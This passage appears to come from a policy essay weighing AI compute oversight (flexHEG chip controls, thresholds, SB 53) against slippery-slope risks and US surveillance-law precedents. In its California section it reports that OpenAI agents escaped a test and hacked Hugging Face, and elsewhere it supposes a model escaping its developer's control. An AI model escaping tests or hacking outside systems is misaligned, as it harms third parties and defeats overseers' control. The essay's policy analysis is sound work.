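| Unprepared government is in time with probability 0.6, not 0.2 | 0.4% | $40 billion |
| Unprepared government is never in time | 1.6% | $160 billion |
| System is ready for only half of the possible emergencies | 0.6% | $60 billion |

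The factors multiply, so people who disagree tenfold about the chance of an emergency also disagree tenfold about the gain. A large enough L makes almost any system look worthwhile, which is why the argument appeals most to people who fear extinction.

The cost is easy to underestimate. Petrie and Aarne, two of the flexHEG's designers, guess that AI developers could tolerate extra costs of 1 to 2 per cent in normal conditions and 5 per cent if regulation required it. If the world spent $500 billion a year on AI data centres, 5 per cent would be $25 billion a year, and the total would exceed the $120 billion gain in less than five years. The calculation should also account for the chance that someone abuses the system.

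The model overstates the value of preparing in one respect, because it counts a late response as useless when it might still avert some of the loss. In another respect it understates that value, because it assumes that a hurried system would work as well as a prepared one.

### How long an unprepared government would need

Building controls into new chips is the slowest response. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) estimates that adding a feature to all the leading designs would take one to four years. Older chips would then remain useful for developing the most advanced models for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day the manufacturer starts work. The estimate of one to four years is a rough guess, because Nvidia doesn't publish its schedules. The estimate of 2.7 to 3.9 years comes from Epoch AI, a research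 institute that tracks trends in AI. In a separate analysis of five recent chip designs, Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and its last use in training a leading model.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives a shorter estimate of two to five years for more secure chips to fill the world's data centres. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could add a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to existing chips in one to three years.

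Rapid growth makes replacement easier in one sense. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. At that rate, chips sold before a new feature appeared would provide only a third of all compute after one year and a ninth after two, even if nobody threw any away. But Barnett warns that the absolute number of untracked chips still matters, because a developer needs only enough of them for one large training run. If the stock keeps tripling each year, waiting two years to add the feature would leave nine times as much compute without it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) makes the same point about delay and therefore favours methods that don't require major changes to chip design.

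Old chips also stay useful for running models long after they are too slow to train the best ones. One expert quoted in *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025) expects a chip to be suitable for training for 18 to 24 months and for answering users' queries for about five years after that. Another estimates that chips physically last five to ten years. Analysts cited by Fortune (2025) expect demand for older chips to stay strong because so many companies need them to run models. If the danger came from running a model, new controls might therefore take most of a decade to reach the relevant chips.

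However, a government that had prepared nothing could still order data centres to switch off. According to Epoch AI, five American companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 72 per cent of compute since 2022 has gone to the United States. The US government could therefore reach much of the world's compute by giving orders to a few firms. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, see no technological obstacle to inspecting data centres or to restricting them from outside the chip. They rated controls inside the chip as far from ready, though Nvidia's location software has since made part of that judgement out of date.

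This objection weakens the claim that preparation saves years. For a crude shutdown at home, t2 might be a few weeks, and the chance that an unprepared government acts in time would be much higher than 0.2. But a shutdown would stop all the harmless work on the same chips. Barnett treats it as a last resort because it would deprive society of the benefits of existing AI models, and officials who feared that loss might hesitate until it was too late. Much of the benefit of preparing is therefore that a government can act more precisely, for example by stopping large training runs while hospitals and businesses continue to use existing models. Preparation saves more time when rival countries must check each other's compliance, because neither would take the other's word that its chips were off.

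### How quickly a prepared government could act

A prepared government could tighten oversight by changing software or firmware, which Petrie and Aarne consider the fastest methods. They suggest, for example, that new firmware could make existing chips stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renewed their authorisation. The manufacturer would have to sign the new firmware.

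A system that uses existing chips would be faster but less secure. Some chips will accept false firmware if an attacker with physical access briefly disturbs the power supply while the chip checks a signature. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) predicts that controls on the AI chip itself will probably have irreparable flaws unless governments and companies make a major effort, which could include replacing millions of chips. In the model, a system built cheaply on today's chips would have a short t1 but a low s, because the most determined developers would evade it.

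FlexHEG devices are meant to offer both speed and security. Once officials had agreed on a new rule and engineers had tested it, it could reach every chip within one three-month update cycle.

But the devices have to be in the data centres first. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), an early memo on the idea, predicted convincing prototypes by the end of 2025 with enough support. Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027. Their estimates suggest that if a manufacturer began work in January 2027, chips with the devices would displace the others between late 2030 and late 2034. Until then the insurance would cover little, so the p in the model should count only emergencies after the system is ready. Retrofitting could make it ready years sooner.

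### How much warning to expect

The best available measure of warning time is the delay between when a dangerous ability first appears and when it spreads. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best models closed, on their own servers, whereas anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without supervision. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* showed in October 2026 that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. If a closed model showed an alarming new hacking skill, officials might have about half a year before anyone could download a model with the same skill.

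With a three-month update cycle, this would leave three or four months to recognise the danger, agree on a response and write the rule. That is tight but possible, while a programme to redesign chips would finish years too late. The delay supports the case for preparing, as long as the danger comes from an ability spreading. If the closed model is itself the danger, for example because it escapes its developer's control, there is no half-year in which to act.

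Warning times may also get shorter. AI companies are trying to automate their own research, and Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was doubling roughly every month. Barnett fears that AI able to do such research could quickly lead to far more dangerous systems. If that happens, an update cycle that looks fast today might be too slow.

It is also hard to say what would count as a warning. Epoch AI's polls in June and September 2026 found no detectable rise in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident since Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, an advanced model. An official waiting for visible harm would have seen no reason to act. This may be because there was no emergency, but officials might see just as little in the months before a real one.

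### When the insurance pays nothing

The insurance fails if nobody recognises the warning. Barnett argues that there may be no reliable sign before a "point of no return", because nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many or how to tell that a model can automate AI research. Barnett concludes that governments should act early. This is a problem for supporters of light oversight, who rely on a warning to know when to tighten it. Without one, a system left at its light setting is no better than no system. Barnett's argument therefore supports stricter measures from the start, and some of Barnett's recommendations are fairly strict, such as location checks that nobody can switch off and limits on selling chips directly to small buyers.

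*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) also questions whether governments can identify and rank new AI threats in time, but its answer is to plan around the responses a government might need in many kinds of crisis. Officials would decide well in advance who would act, and with what authority, money and expertise. This shortens t1 without changing the chips, and costs very little. It cannot help if a crisis leaves no time to respond.

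A government may also see the danger and do nothing. Barnett expects the economy, the armed forces and ordinary people to depend more and more on AI, which would make restraint more disruptive and less popular. AI companies would lobby against restrictions, perhaps with the help of persuasive AI. Rival countries might refuse inspections, although the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive ones under their nuclear arms treaties. A serious accident could change minds quickly, and Barnett and colleagues include a "Last-minute Wake-up" plan for governments that act only after substantial harm. By then, even a perfect response could avert only part of the loss.

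Finally, the dangerous work may run on chips that the system doesn't cover, such as smuggled chips, old chips, chips in secret military sites or, under the Chip Security Act, any chips inside the United States. A system that covers 90 per cent of compute doesn't necessarily avert 90 per cent of the danger, because a developer who wants to avoid the rules will look for the other 10 per cent. Scher and Thiergart describe how a state could split a training run across 20 data centres with 5,000 chips each instead of using one with 100,000. Even if this cost 30 per cent more, they think a state could easily afford it.

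Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, accept that small amounts of compute would remain outside any system and that governments would have to register older chips separately. They argue that such a system could still govern the most powerful models, which need the most compute. Their argument is persuasive for training, at least until better methods let developers train dangerous models with far fewer chips. It is weaker once a dangerous model exists. Barnett points out that a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train can run on a small cluster, and that nobody knows how to prove to another country that every copy is gone. Tightening the rules for large data centres would do little about a model that thousands of people had already downloaded. To prevent that, officials would have to act before the model's release,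 when perhaps only the developer knows what it can do.

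## How light monitoring grows

Officials who have to act before a model's release will want to know more about what developers are doing and to hear from more of them. Critics expect these demands to make light monitoring much heavier, one reasonable step at a time. That prediction counts against light monitoring only if adopting it makes the later steps more likely.

### When a slippery slope argument is sound

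In *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, the economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman count one step as leading to another if it makes the other more likely. People often dismiss slippery slope arguments as fallacies by applying a stricter test, that the first step must make the later one inevitable, which it seldom does.

Call the modest first step A and the feared later step B. The argument succeeds against A when:

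[P(B | A) − P(B | not A)] × harm of B > benefit of A

P(B | A) is the probability of heavy oversight (B) if the government adopts light oversight (A), and P(B | not A) is the probability if it doesn't. Critics need to show that light oversight makes heavy oversight more likely, not just that one might follow the other. If heavy oversight was coming anyway, refusing light oversight wouldn't prevent it. But supporters can't dismiss the argument just because B is unlikely. If A raises the probability of B by 2 percentage points and B would do $1 trillion of harm, A adds $20 billion in expected harm. Supporters also multiply a small probability by a very large loss when they argue for oversight as insurance, so they can hardly object to the method.

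*The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, by the law professor Volokh (2003), describes ways in which one decision can make a later one more likely. *Slippery Slope June*, from his later serialisation of the article in blog posts, opens with the claim that gun registration might lead to confiscation, because a list of guns and their owners would make it much easier for police to collect the guns.

A chip register is the nearest equivalent, since a government that wanted to seize or disable chips would first need to know who had them. However, the result of the test depends on who owns the chips. Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, and officials can find their data centres without a register, so a register would hardly change the chance of a government shutting those data centres down. It would matter much more to a small cloud company abroad, whose few hundred chips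 officials might otherwise never notice.

### Volokh's mechanisms applied to chips

The simplest way light monitoring can grow is by making further monitoring cheaper. Volokh imagines a city that puts up street cameras without keeping a permanent archive or using face recognition. Some residents oppose those additions on principle, others only because of the expense. Once the city has paid for the cameras, the additions are cheap, and residents who objected to the expense may support them. In *Being Alert to the Slippery Slope Risk*, Volokh therefore advises legislators and voters to consider how each proposal would change the cost of later ones.

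Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence already monitors the performance of chips. A further rule could make owners submit records of how busy their chips have been, which an analyst might use to infer a large training run. That rule would need little new software. Supporters sometimes present this ease of extension as a merit. Aarne and Petrie, for example, would register even fairly weak data-centre chips, partly because this would make it "much more feasible to extend additional oversight to these chips later". Whether someone sees that as a useful option or a slippery slope depends on whether they trust the officials who would later be in charge.

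A first step can also change attitudes. Volokh, in *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes*, quotes the columnist Charles Krauthammer, who wanted a total gun ban and valued a ban on assault weapons because it would "desensitize the public". People often assume that if a rule exists, the reasons for it are probably sound. Someone used to location checks on exported chips might come to believe that anyone with a powerful chip should have to account for it to the government, and see no reason to exempt a data centre in Texas. But Volokh adds that the lessons people draw from a law depend on what they think its reasons are. If the public thinks the checks exist to stop smuggling to China, they will do little to change its views on monitoring AI at home. A law's stated purpose can therefore matter even if no court enforces that purpose.

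Volokh also observes that busy people tend to ignore small changes. Compute oversight is easy to tighten in small steps because many of its settings are numbers. An overseer could replace a yearly audit with a quarterly one and then with a daily signal, or make a location check accurate to 20 miles instead of 50. Together, such changes would turn occasional visits into constant tracking, even though no single one would justify a campaign against it.

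A moderate rule is sometimes abandoned because it is too much trouble to run, as Volokh explains in *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes*. The Chip Security Act's exemption for gaming cards could fail this way. Aarne and Petrie note that Nvidia's best gaming cards are not dramatically weaker at AI work than its data-centre chips. If smugglers began building clusters from them, officials would have to judge what each product was for, and might prefer a simple rule covering every chip above a certain speed. Aarne and Petrie advise against such a rule because nobody could recall the gaming cards already in people's homes, so new restrictions would do little to stop criminals. Their reasoning is good, but it might not persuade officials tired of deciding borderline cases.

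A first step can also shift political power. Volokh's *Types of Political Power Slippery Slopes* gives the example of changes to voting rules, which affect who decides later questions. Chip checks would create companies that sell verification tools and a government office with a budget, and both would have reasons to lobby for more checks.

Political momentum builds when a victory on one measure suggests that a movement is winning, which attracts allies for the next. Foster plans to propose operating licences for chips just after the Chip Security Act came close to passing. Foster already wanted something similar in 2025, so the Act didn't prompt the idea, but a unanimous committee vote for chip tracking may well improve the next bill's chances.

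Fear of momentum can also deprive society of a useful measure. Volokh, in *Reacting to the Possibility of Slippage*, points out that people who like a measure may oppose it to prevent another that could follow. One remedy is to pair the first measure with something its opponents want. The Chip Security Act does this in a small way by including a request for recommendations on relaxing export rules.

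None of this shows how often governments slide from A to B. Volokh's article describes possible mechanisms and leaves econometric, historical and psychological studies of them to later researchers.

### Function creep

Most of these mechanisms make a system bigger, while function creep changes what it is for. In *The concept of function creep*, Koops (2021) defines it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". A system's "proper activity" is what people understand it to be for. The change is imperceptible because each new use looks like more of the same, even when the result is a different kind of system. The change is contestable because it deserves debate, and Koops argues that people who complain of function creep are in effect calling for one.

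Records kept to help law enforcement can later be used to pressure allies, even if the records themselves don't change. Suppose the Commerce Department keeps a register of the location and current user of each American AI chip abroad. Investigators first use it to catch smugglers. Licensing officials then consult it when deciding which foreign cloud companies may buy more chips. Later, a trade negotiator uses it to find the countries that depend most on American chips and threatens to cut them off.

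Fleet Intelligence began as an optional performance monitor, but some customers must now use it to prove location. The change only partly fits Koops's definition, because Nvidia announced it openly and anyone could object.

An essay published by the AI Now Institute, a research group that often criticises the technology industry, argues in reply that Koops and others are wrong to treat function creep as an exception. It argues that people should expect algorithmic systems to be repurposed because the ability to take on new functions is "one of their core features". This description fits flexHEG devices, whose designers advertise updatable rules as the main advantage. If the essay is right, a promise of narrow use gives little assurance unless something enforces it. Still, we can't infer from the ease of adding functions how many of the additions will be harmful.

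### Falling compute needs

Compute oversight is under a pressure to expand that street cameras are not, because a threshold must fall as algorithms improve if it is to keep catching models of the same ability. After t years it would have to be:

T(t) = T(0) / g^t

Here T(0) is the original threshold and g is the yearly gain in efficiency. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates this gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a threshold of 10^26 operations would have to fall by a factor of 216 (6^3) in three years, to about 4.6 × 10^23. This could be done with cuts of about 14 per cent a month, which are small enough for busy people to ignore.

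The table also shows a threefold gain, for comparison. The costs are based on $100 million for a run of 10^26 operations, the minimum that Sastry and colleagues calculated at 2024 prices.

| Years from now | Threshold at a sixfold yearly gain | Cost of renting that much compute | Threshold at a threefold yearly gain | Cost of renting that much compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | $100 million | 10^26 | $100 million |
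| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | $17 million | 3.3 × 10^25 | $33 million |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | $2.8 million | 1.1 × 10^25 | $11 million |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | $460,000 | 3.7 × 10^24 | $3.7 million |

At today's threshold, oversight covers a handful of very rich companies. Start-ups, well-funded university laboratories and hospital research groups could manage a run of 4.6 × 10^23 operations, which would take about 200 H100 chips three months. After a fourth year the threshold would be below 10^23, and renting enough compute to reach it would cost about $77,000. The early assurance that compute oversight does not affect universities would no longer be true, even though nobody had changed the system's purpose.

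The sixfold figure may exaggerate how far the threshold has to fall. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In one hypothetical example, a technique makes a run of 10^20 operations only 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10^25 four times as efficient. Gains measured on the largest models would then overstate how quickly a small laboratory could catch up. If the gain were threefold rather than sixfold, the threshold after three years would still exclude most universities.

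California and New York set their legal threshold at 10^26 operations, while the EU uses 10^25 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining frontier model*). Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. California's definition of a "frontier model", quoted in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, includes the compute for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but most of the year's Claude models fall outside it. Anthropic would still count as a "frontier developer" if it had trained a single model above the threshold.

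The law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warned of the opposite problem, "scope creep", in which growing training runs would push more developers over a fixed threshold. Such a threshold may catch a harmless model that needed a lot of compute and at the same time miss a dangerous one that needed less.

Anthropic's disclosure alarmed some people who favour compute oversight. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, called it "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong user, replied that Anthropic's largest models may well have exceeded 10^26 operations, and that the important question is how much compute the most dangerous abilities require. Nesov reasoned that if Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods are three times as efficient,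 matching it would still take 10^26. These numbers are guesses, but they suggest that today's threshold could still catch an attempt to copy the strongest models, at least until methods become more efficient again.

Aarne and Petrie don't think the threshold has to fall indefinitely. Better algorithms also strengthen the largest developers, who can use their more capable models to build defences against weaker ones. Monitoring could then cover only the most capable models at any given time and let older abilities spread. Small laboratories would stay outside the system, but only if the defences arrived in time. Aarne and Petrie expect governments to keep renegotiating their thresholds, tightening them if small clusters prove more dangerous than expected and loosening them if they prove safer.

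Officials could also stop relying on compute. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan welcomes the idea but sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Pretraining loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. And while an outsider can estimate compute from chips and electricity, measuring loss requires access to the model or trust in its developer. Switching to a more accurate measure could therefore require more intrusive monitoring.

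Some critics already object to how broadly lawmakers define the AI models they regulate. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that if the definition is too broad, "relatively benign models face unnecessary regulation". *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, criticizes state bills that cover models costing as little as $5 million. It predicts that the "emerging state patchwork will only grow more complicated and difficult to comply with". If the cost of reaching a fixed threshold fell sixfold each year, a threshold that costs $100 million to reach today would cost $5 million in about 20 months.

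### California's first year

In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a strict AI safety bill. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes how the law lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices and allows the state to check their claims.

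Political pressure can also make oversight lighter, as it appears to have done with SB 53, which legislators narrowed before it passed. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, they dropped independent audits planned from 2030 and raised the revenue threshold for the strictest duties from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covered.

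In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, and Wiener called Newsom's choice of the narrower law a mistake, according to Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). In August OpenAI, which had originally opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). On 18 November the Governor of California announced "next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight" in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Meanwhile New York and Illinois had passed their own frontier-AI laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

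In a little over a year, California had gone from requiring disclosure to planning mandatory standards. Some supporters had wanted this kind of growth. Singer and colleagues call SB 53 "a critical first step" and say more should follow.

Even without SB 53, the hack would have alarmed California's legislators, and they might have gone straight back to the stricter SB 1047. But SB 53 probably made the next step easier by giving them a text to amend and a visible gap to close. They were also responding to a real incident, as supporters of adjustable oversight would want, so the episode is better evidence that light laws grow than that they grow without good cause.

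### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The risk of abuse depends on whether governments would use power over AI companies for purposes other than safety. A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic provides some evidence. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The contract prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

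Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) bases its chronology on the appeals court's opinion. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude, and Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth determined that using Claude in the department's systems presented a "significant supply chain risk". Three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. The restrictions also cover defence contractors using Claude in their Pentagon work.

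The Pentagon relied on two legal powers, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. The court considered it unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, made under a 2018 procurement law. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a national-security risk. That ruling still stood in mid-November.

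Neither power concerns chips, and a customer may normally refuse a supplier whose terms it dislikes. But officials applied laws about insecure supply chains to a company during a contract dispute with it. If the San Francisco judge was right, they used one of those laws to punish speech, and Anthropic waited about five months for that ruling. If the appeals court was right, the 2018 law is broad enough to cover a supplier whose limits on the use of its product worry the government. Critics of compute oversight can cite either ruling, since a government might exceed the legal limits on its power or find that those limits already allow a great deal.

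The case is weaker evidence of a slippery slope because the Pentagon needed no compute oversight to do any of this, so refusing to monitor chips would not have protected Anthropic. The concern is that a government could apply much more pressure if it also controlled the chips. Anthropic lost military business because of the designation, but an official who could refuse to renew a company's chip licences could stop its work altogether. Aarne and Petrie concede that such licences would give a government "substantially more power over individual users" and that it could abuse this power.

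### "Some form of oversight regardless"

Aarne and Petrie also give the best reply to the critics. They argue that governments are unlikely to build anything like a comprehensive flexHEG system unless they come to see AI as about as dangerous as nuclear technology. Governments that believed this would "likely seek to implement some form of oversight regardless". The United States already restricts and monitors chip exports. A system prepared in advance could at least make oversight more private, more transparent and less dependent on a single country.

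In terms of the test, the reply is that P(B | not A) is already high, because a frightened government without precise tools would probably use crude ones. Refusing the light system could therefore leave people with something worse. Aarne and Petrie add that devices used only for verification would give governments no new power to restrict computing. Users would know what they were proving and could refuse an illegal demand. But Aarne and Petrie also expect verification to depend on the threat of punishment for people who don't comply, which limits that protection.

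The reply is convincing for a government that already believes in the danger, but it doesn't cover one that sees no emergency and still finds the controls useful. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the government becomes convinced of the danger. If it does, the chance of heavy oversight is 90 per cent with a light system in place and 80 per cent without one. If it doesn't, the chances are 6 per cent and 1 per cent. These figures are only illustrative.

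| | Chance of the situation | Heavy oversight with a light system | Heavy oversight without one | Contribution to the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government convinced of the danger | 10% | 90% | 80% | 1 percentage point |
| Government not convinced | 90% | 6% | 1% | 4.5 percentage points |

The light system raises the overall chance of heavy oversight from 8.9 to 14.4 per cent, and most of the increase comes from situations in which the government sees no great danger. Someone who thought the government was much more likely to be alarmed would get a different result.

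The premise about when governments would act also fits flexHEG better than it fits light oversight. Congress is close to requiring location checks to catch smugglers, without having had to decide whether AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons. Governments can therefore install the first parts of an expandable system long before they are convinced of the danger meant to justify expanding it. Until then, protection against abuse depends on the limits already in the law and the chips.

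## Legal limits and how well they have held

A statute can restrict what officials use a system for, set an end date for their power, require a judge's approval or give citizens a right that the government must respect. The United States has tried all of these limits in its surveillance and emergency laws, often on powers that officials wanted in place before they needed them.

### A phone network built for wiretaps

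The closest precedent for expandable chip controls is the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), which Congress passed in 1994 because digital switches and mobile phones were making calls harder to tap. CALEA requires phone companies to build their networks so that they can pick out any one customer's calls and deliver them to the police. It gives the police no new right to listen. Other laws govern when they may use this capability, and they normally still need a court order for each tap.

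Congress wrote several limits into the act. It exempted "information services", which at the time included email and internet access. Police agencies could not dictate the design of equipment, and companies did not have to decrypt messages if they lacked the key. But another clause let the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms regulator, extend the act to a service that replaced a substantial part of local telephone service.

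In 2004 the Justice Department, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration asked the FCC to use that clause. The FCC agreed in August 2005, and Congress never voted on the change. Broadband providers, and internet phone companies whose customers could call ordinary numbers, had until May 2007 to comply. Universities and civil-liberties groups were among those who sued, and in 2006 a federal appeals court upheld most of the FCC's decision by two votes to one.

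The exemption that had reassured internet companies in 1994 lasted only eleven years, although supporters of the extension could fairly say that its purpose had not changed. People were moving their calls to the internet, and the police wanted to keep an ability they already had. An official could defend a falling compute threshold in the same way.

The limit on decryption has lasted much longer. FBI directors spent years asking for access to encrypted messages, but Congress did not amend CALEA to require it. The FCC could extend CALEA to broadband by reading an existing clause broadly, whereas removing the decryption limit would have required a new law. If that is why the limit lasted, the weakest points in the Chip Security Act are the phrase "any other method" and the Secretary's power to add countries to the list of forbidden destinations.

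Even when officials respect a legal limit, outsiders who break into the system can ignore it. In November 2024 the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency announced that hackers linked to China had broken into American telecoms companies and copied data, including information that police had requested under court orders.

### How a court approved bulk collection

Section 215 of the Patriot Act, passed weeks after the attacks of September 2001, let the FBI obtain business records for terrorism investigations. From 2006, a purpose limit required the records to be "relevant" to an authorised investigation. The FBI also needed approval from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret and usually hears only the government's side.

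In May 2006 the court accepted that the records of nearly all Americans' phone calls were relevant, because analysts might need any of them to trace a suspect's contacts. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what the callers said. The court renewed its approval about every 90 days. The public learned of the programme only in June 2013, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA).

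The programme shrank quickly after that. A federal privacy board reported in 2014 that it could find no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of a terrorism investigation. In May 2015 an appeals court in New York ruled that Section 215 had never authorised bulk collection. Congress banned it the next month, leaving the records with phone companies and requiring the NSA to get the surveillance court's approval to request those linked to a particular suspect. Congress also told the surveillance court to appoint outside lawyers in important cases, so judges would hear another side.

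The replacement was narrower but still large. In 2017 the NSA received more than 500 million call records, including duplicates, from orders covering 40 targets. It later found that companies had sent it records it had no authority to receive, deleted three years of data and shut the programme down. Section 215 expired on 15 March 2020, when the House and Senate could not agree on a renewal. Investigators may still use it for cases that began earlier, but new cases fall under a much narrower version of the law from before 2001.

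A secret interpretation of the word "relevant" therefore defeated both the court and the purpose limit for nine years. With a chip register, an official could similarly argue that every cloud customer's records are relevant to export control, since any customer might be a front for a banned one. A requirement to publish such legal interpretations would let outsiders object in the first year instead of the seventh. It would barely weaken the insurance, because a smuggler gains little from knowing how a court reads a statute.

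### Section 702 reaches its expiry date

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), added in 2008, lets intelligence agencies obtain from American companies the calls, emails and messages of foreigners abroad. The FISA court reviews the government's procedures and can then authorise the surveillance for up to a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The court does not approve individual targets, of which there were about 350,000 in 2025, according to an official estimate cited in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), published by the privacy group anoni.net.

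Americans' communications with a target end up in the same database, and the FBI can search it for those Americans without a warrant. It made 119,383 such searches in 2022 and 5,518 in 2024, before the number rose to 7,413 in 2025. The FBI's internal approval rules, which Congress wrote into law in 2024, probably explain part of the fall since 2022. Intrusive use of a system can therefore shrink a great deal while the system stays in place.

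Congress gave Section 702 an expiry date, but in 2026 it did not agree on a longer renewal in time. In April, Republican leaders failed to pass first a five-year renewal and then the 18-month one that President Trump wanted. Congress instead passed a stopgap that lasted until 30 April (New Hampshire Public Radio, *Congress extends controversial surveillance powers for 10 days*, 2026). A second stopgap, which passed the House by 261 votes to 111, ran to 12 June (Bloomberg Government, *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers*, 2026).

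Then Trump chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official and political ally, to oversee the intelligence agencies. After that, Democrats opposed any further extension of Section 702, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026). On 11 June the House rejected a last attempt to extend it, and the law lapsed the next day for the first time since 2008, as EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) had predicted.

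Surveillance under Section 702 continued after the law expired, though the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, celebrated the expiry in *Victory! 702 has Expired!* (McKinney, 2026). The court had approved another year of surveillance in March, and a transition clause keeps existing orders in effect until they run out. Companies must still hand over data in the meantime, according to *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026). The last orders expire on 17 March 2027, nine months after the law did. After that, unless Congress acts, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

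Some politicians have already looked for a way around the deadline. Six days before the lapse, the Republican senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley urged the administration to draft, "if necessary", an executive order that would authorise surveillance to fill the gap. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that leading Democrats on the intelligence committees support restoring the law before newly elected members arrive, while Senator Ron Wyden is holding out for a warrant requirement. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes how the renewal could be added to the annual defence bill. Supporters of the Chip Security Act have attached it to the same bill.

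The sunset clause gave opponents bargaining power, but the law lapsed largely because of a quarrel over an appointment, which had little to do with whether the surveillance was useful or abusive. The government has said that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702. If Congress could let that law expire, it could also let a compute-oversight law expire in the year before an AI emergency. A transition clause reduces this danger by giving legislators some months to reconsider, but it also makes people under surveillance wait longer for relief.

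### Emergencies that presidents keep renewing

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 lets the president decide whether to extend their own emergency powers. Declaring a national emergency gives the president access to more than 130 powers that Congress has written in advance. The declaration lapses after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it, as Harvard EELP's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026) explains.

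Congress passed the National Emergencies Act because earlier emergencies had never ended. Senators had discovered that President Truman's 1950 declaration, made for the Korean War, was still in force and that the government was using it to help fight the war in Vietnam. The act originally let Congress end an emergency without the president's signature, but in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that provisions of this kind were unconstitutional. If the president vetoes a resolution to end an emergency, Congress now needs a two-thirds majority in both houses to override the veto. In 2019 Congress voted twice to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to build a border wall, and Trump vetoed both resolutions.

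Goitein (2024) told the Senate in *Statement of Elizabeth Goitein* that presidents had declared 79 emergencies since the National Emergencies Act took effect, and that 43 were still in force. The average length was close to a decade, and 31 had lasted longer than that. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, which runs to June 2026, has 91 entries. Presidents were still renewing 24 emergencies more than ten years old, the oldest declared in 1979 over the Iran hostage crisis.

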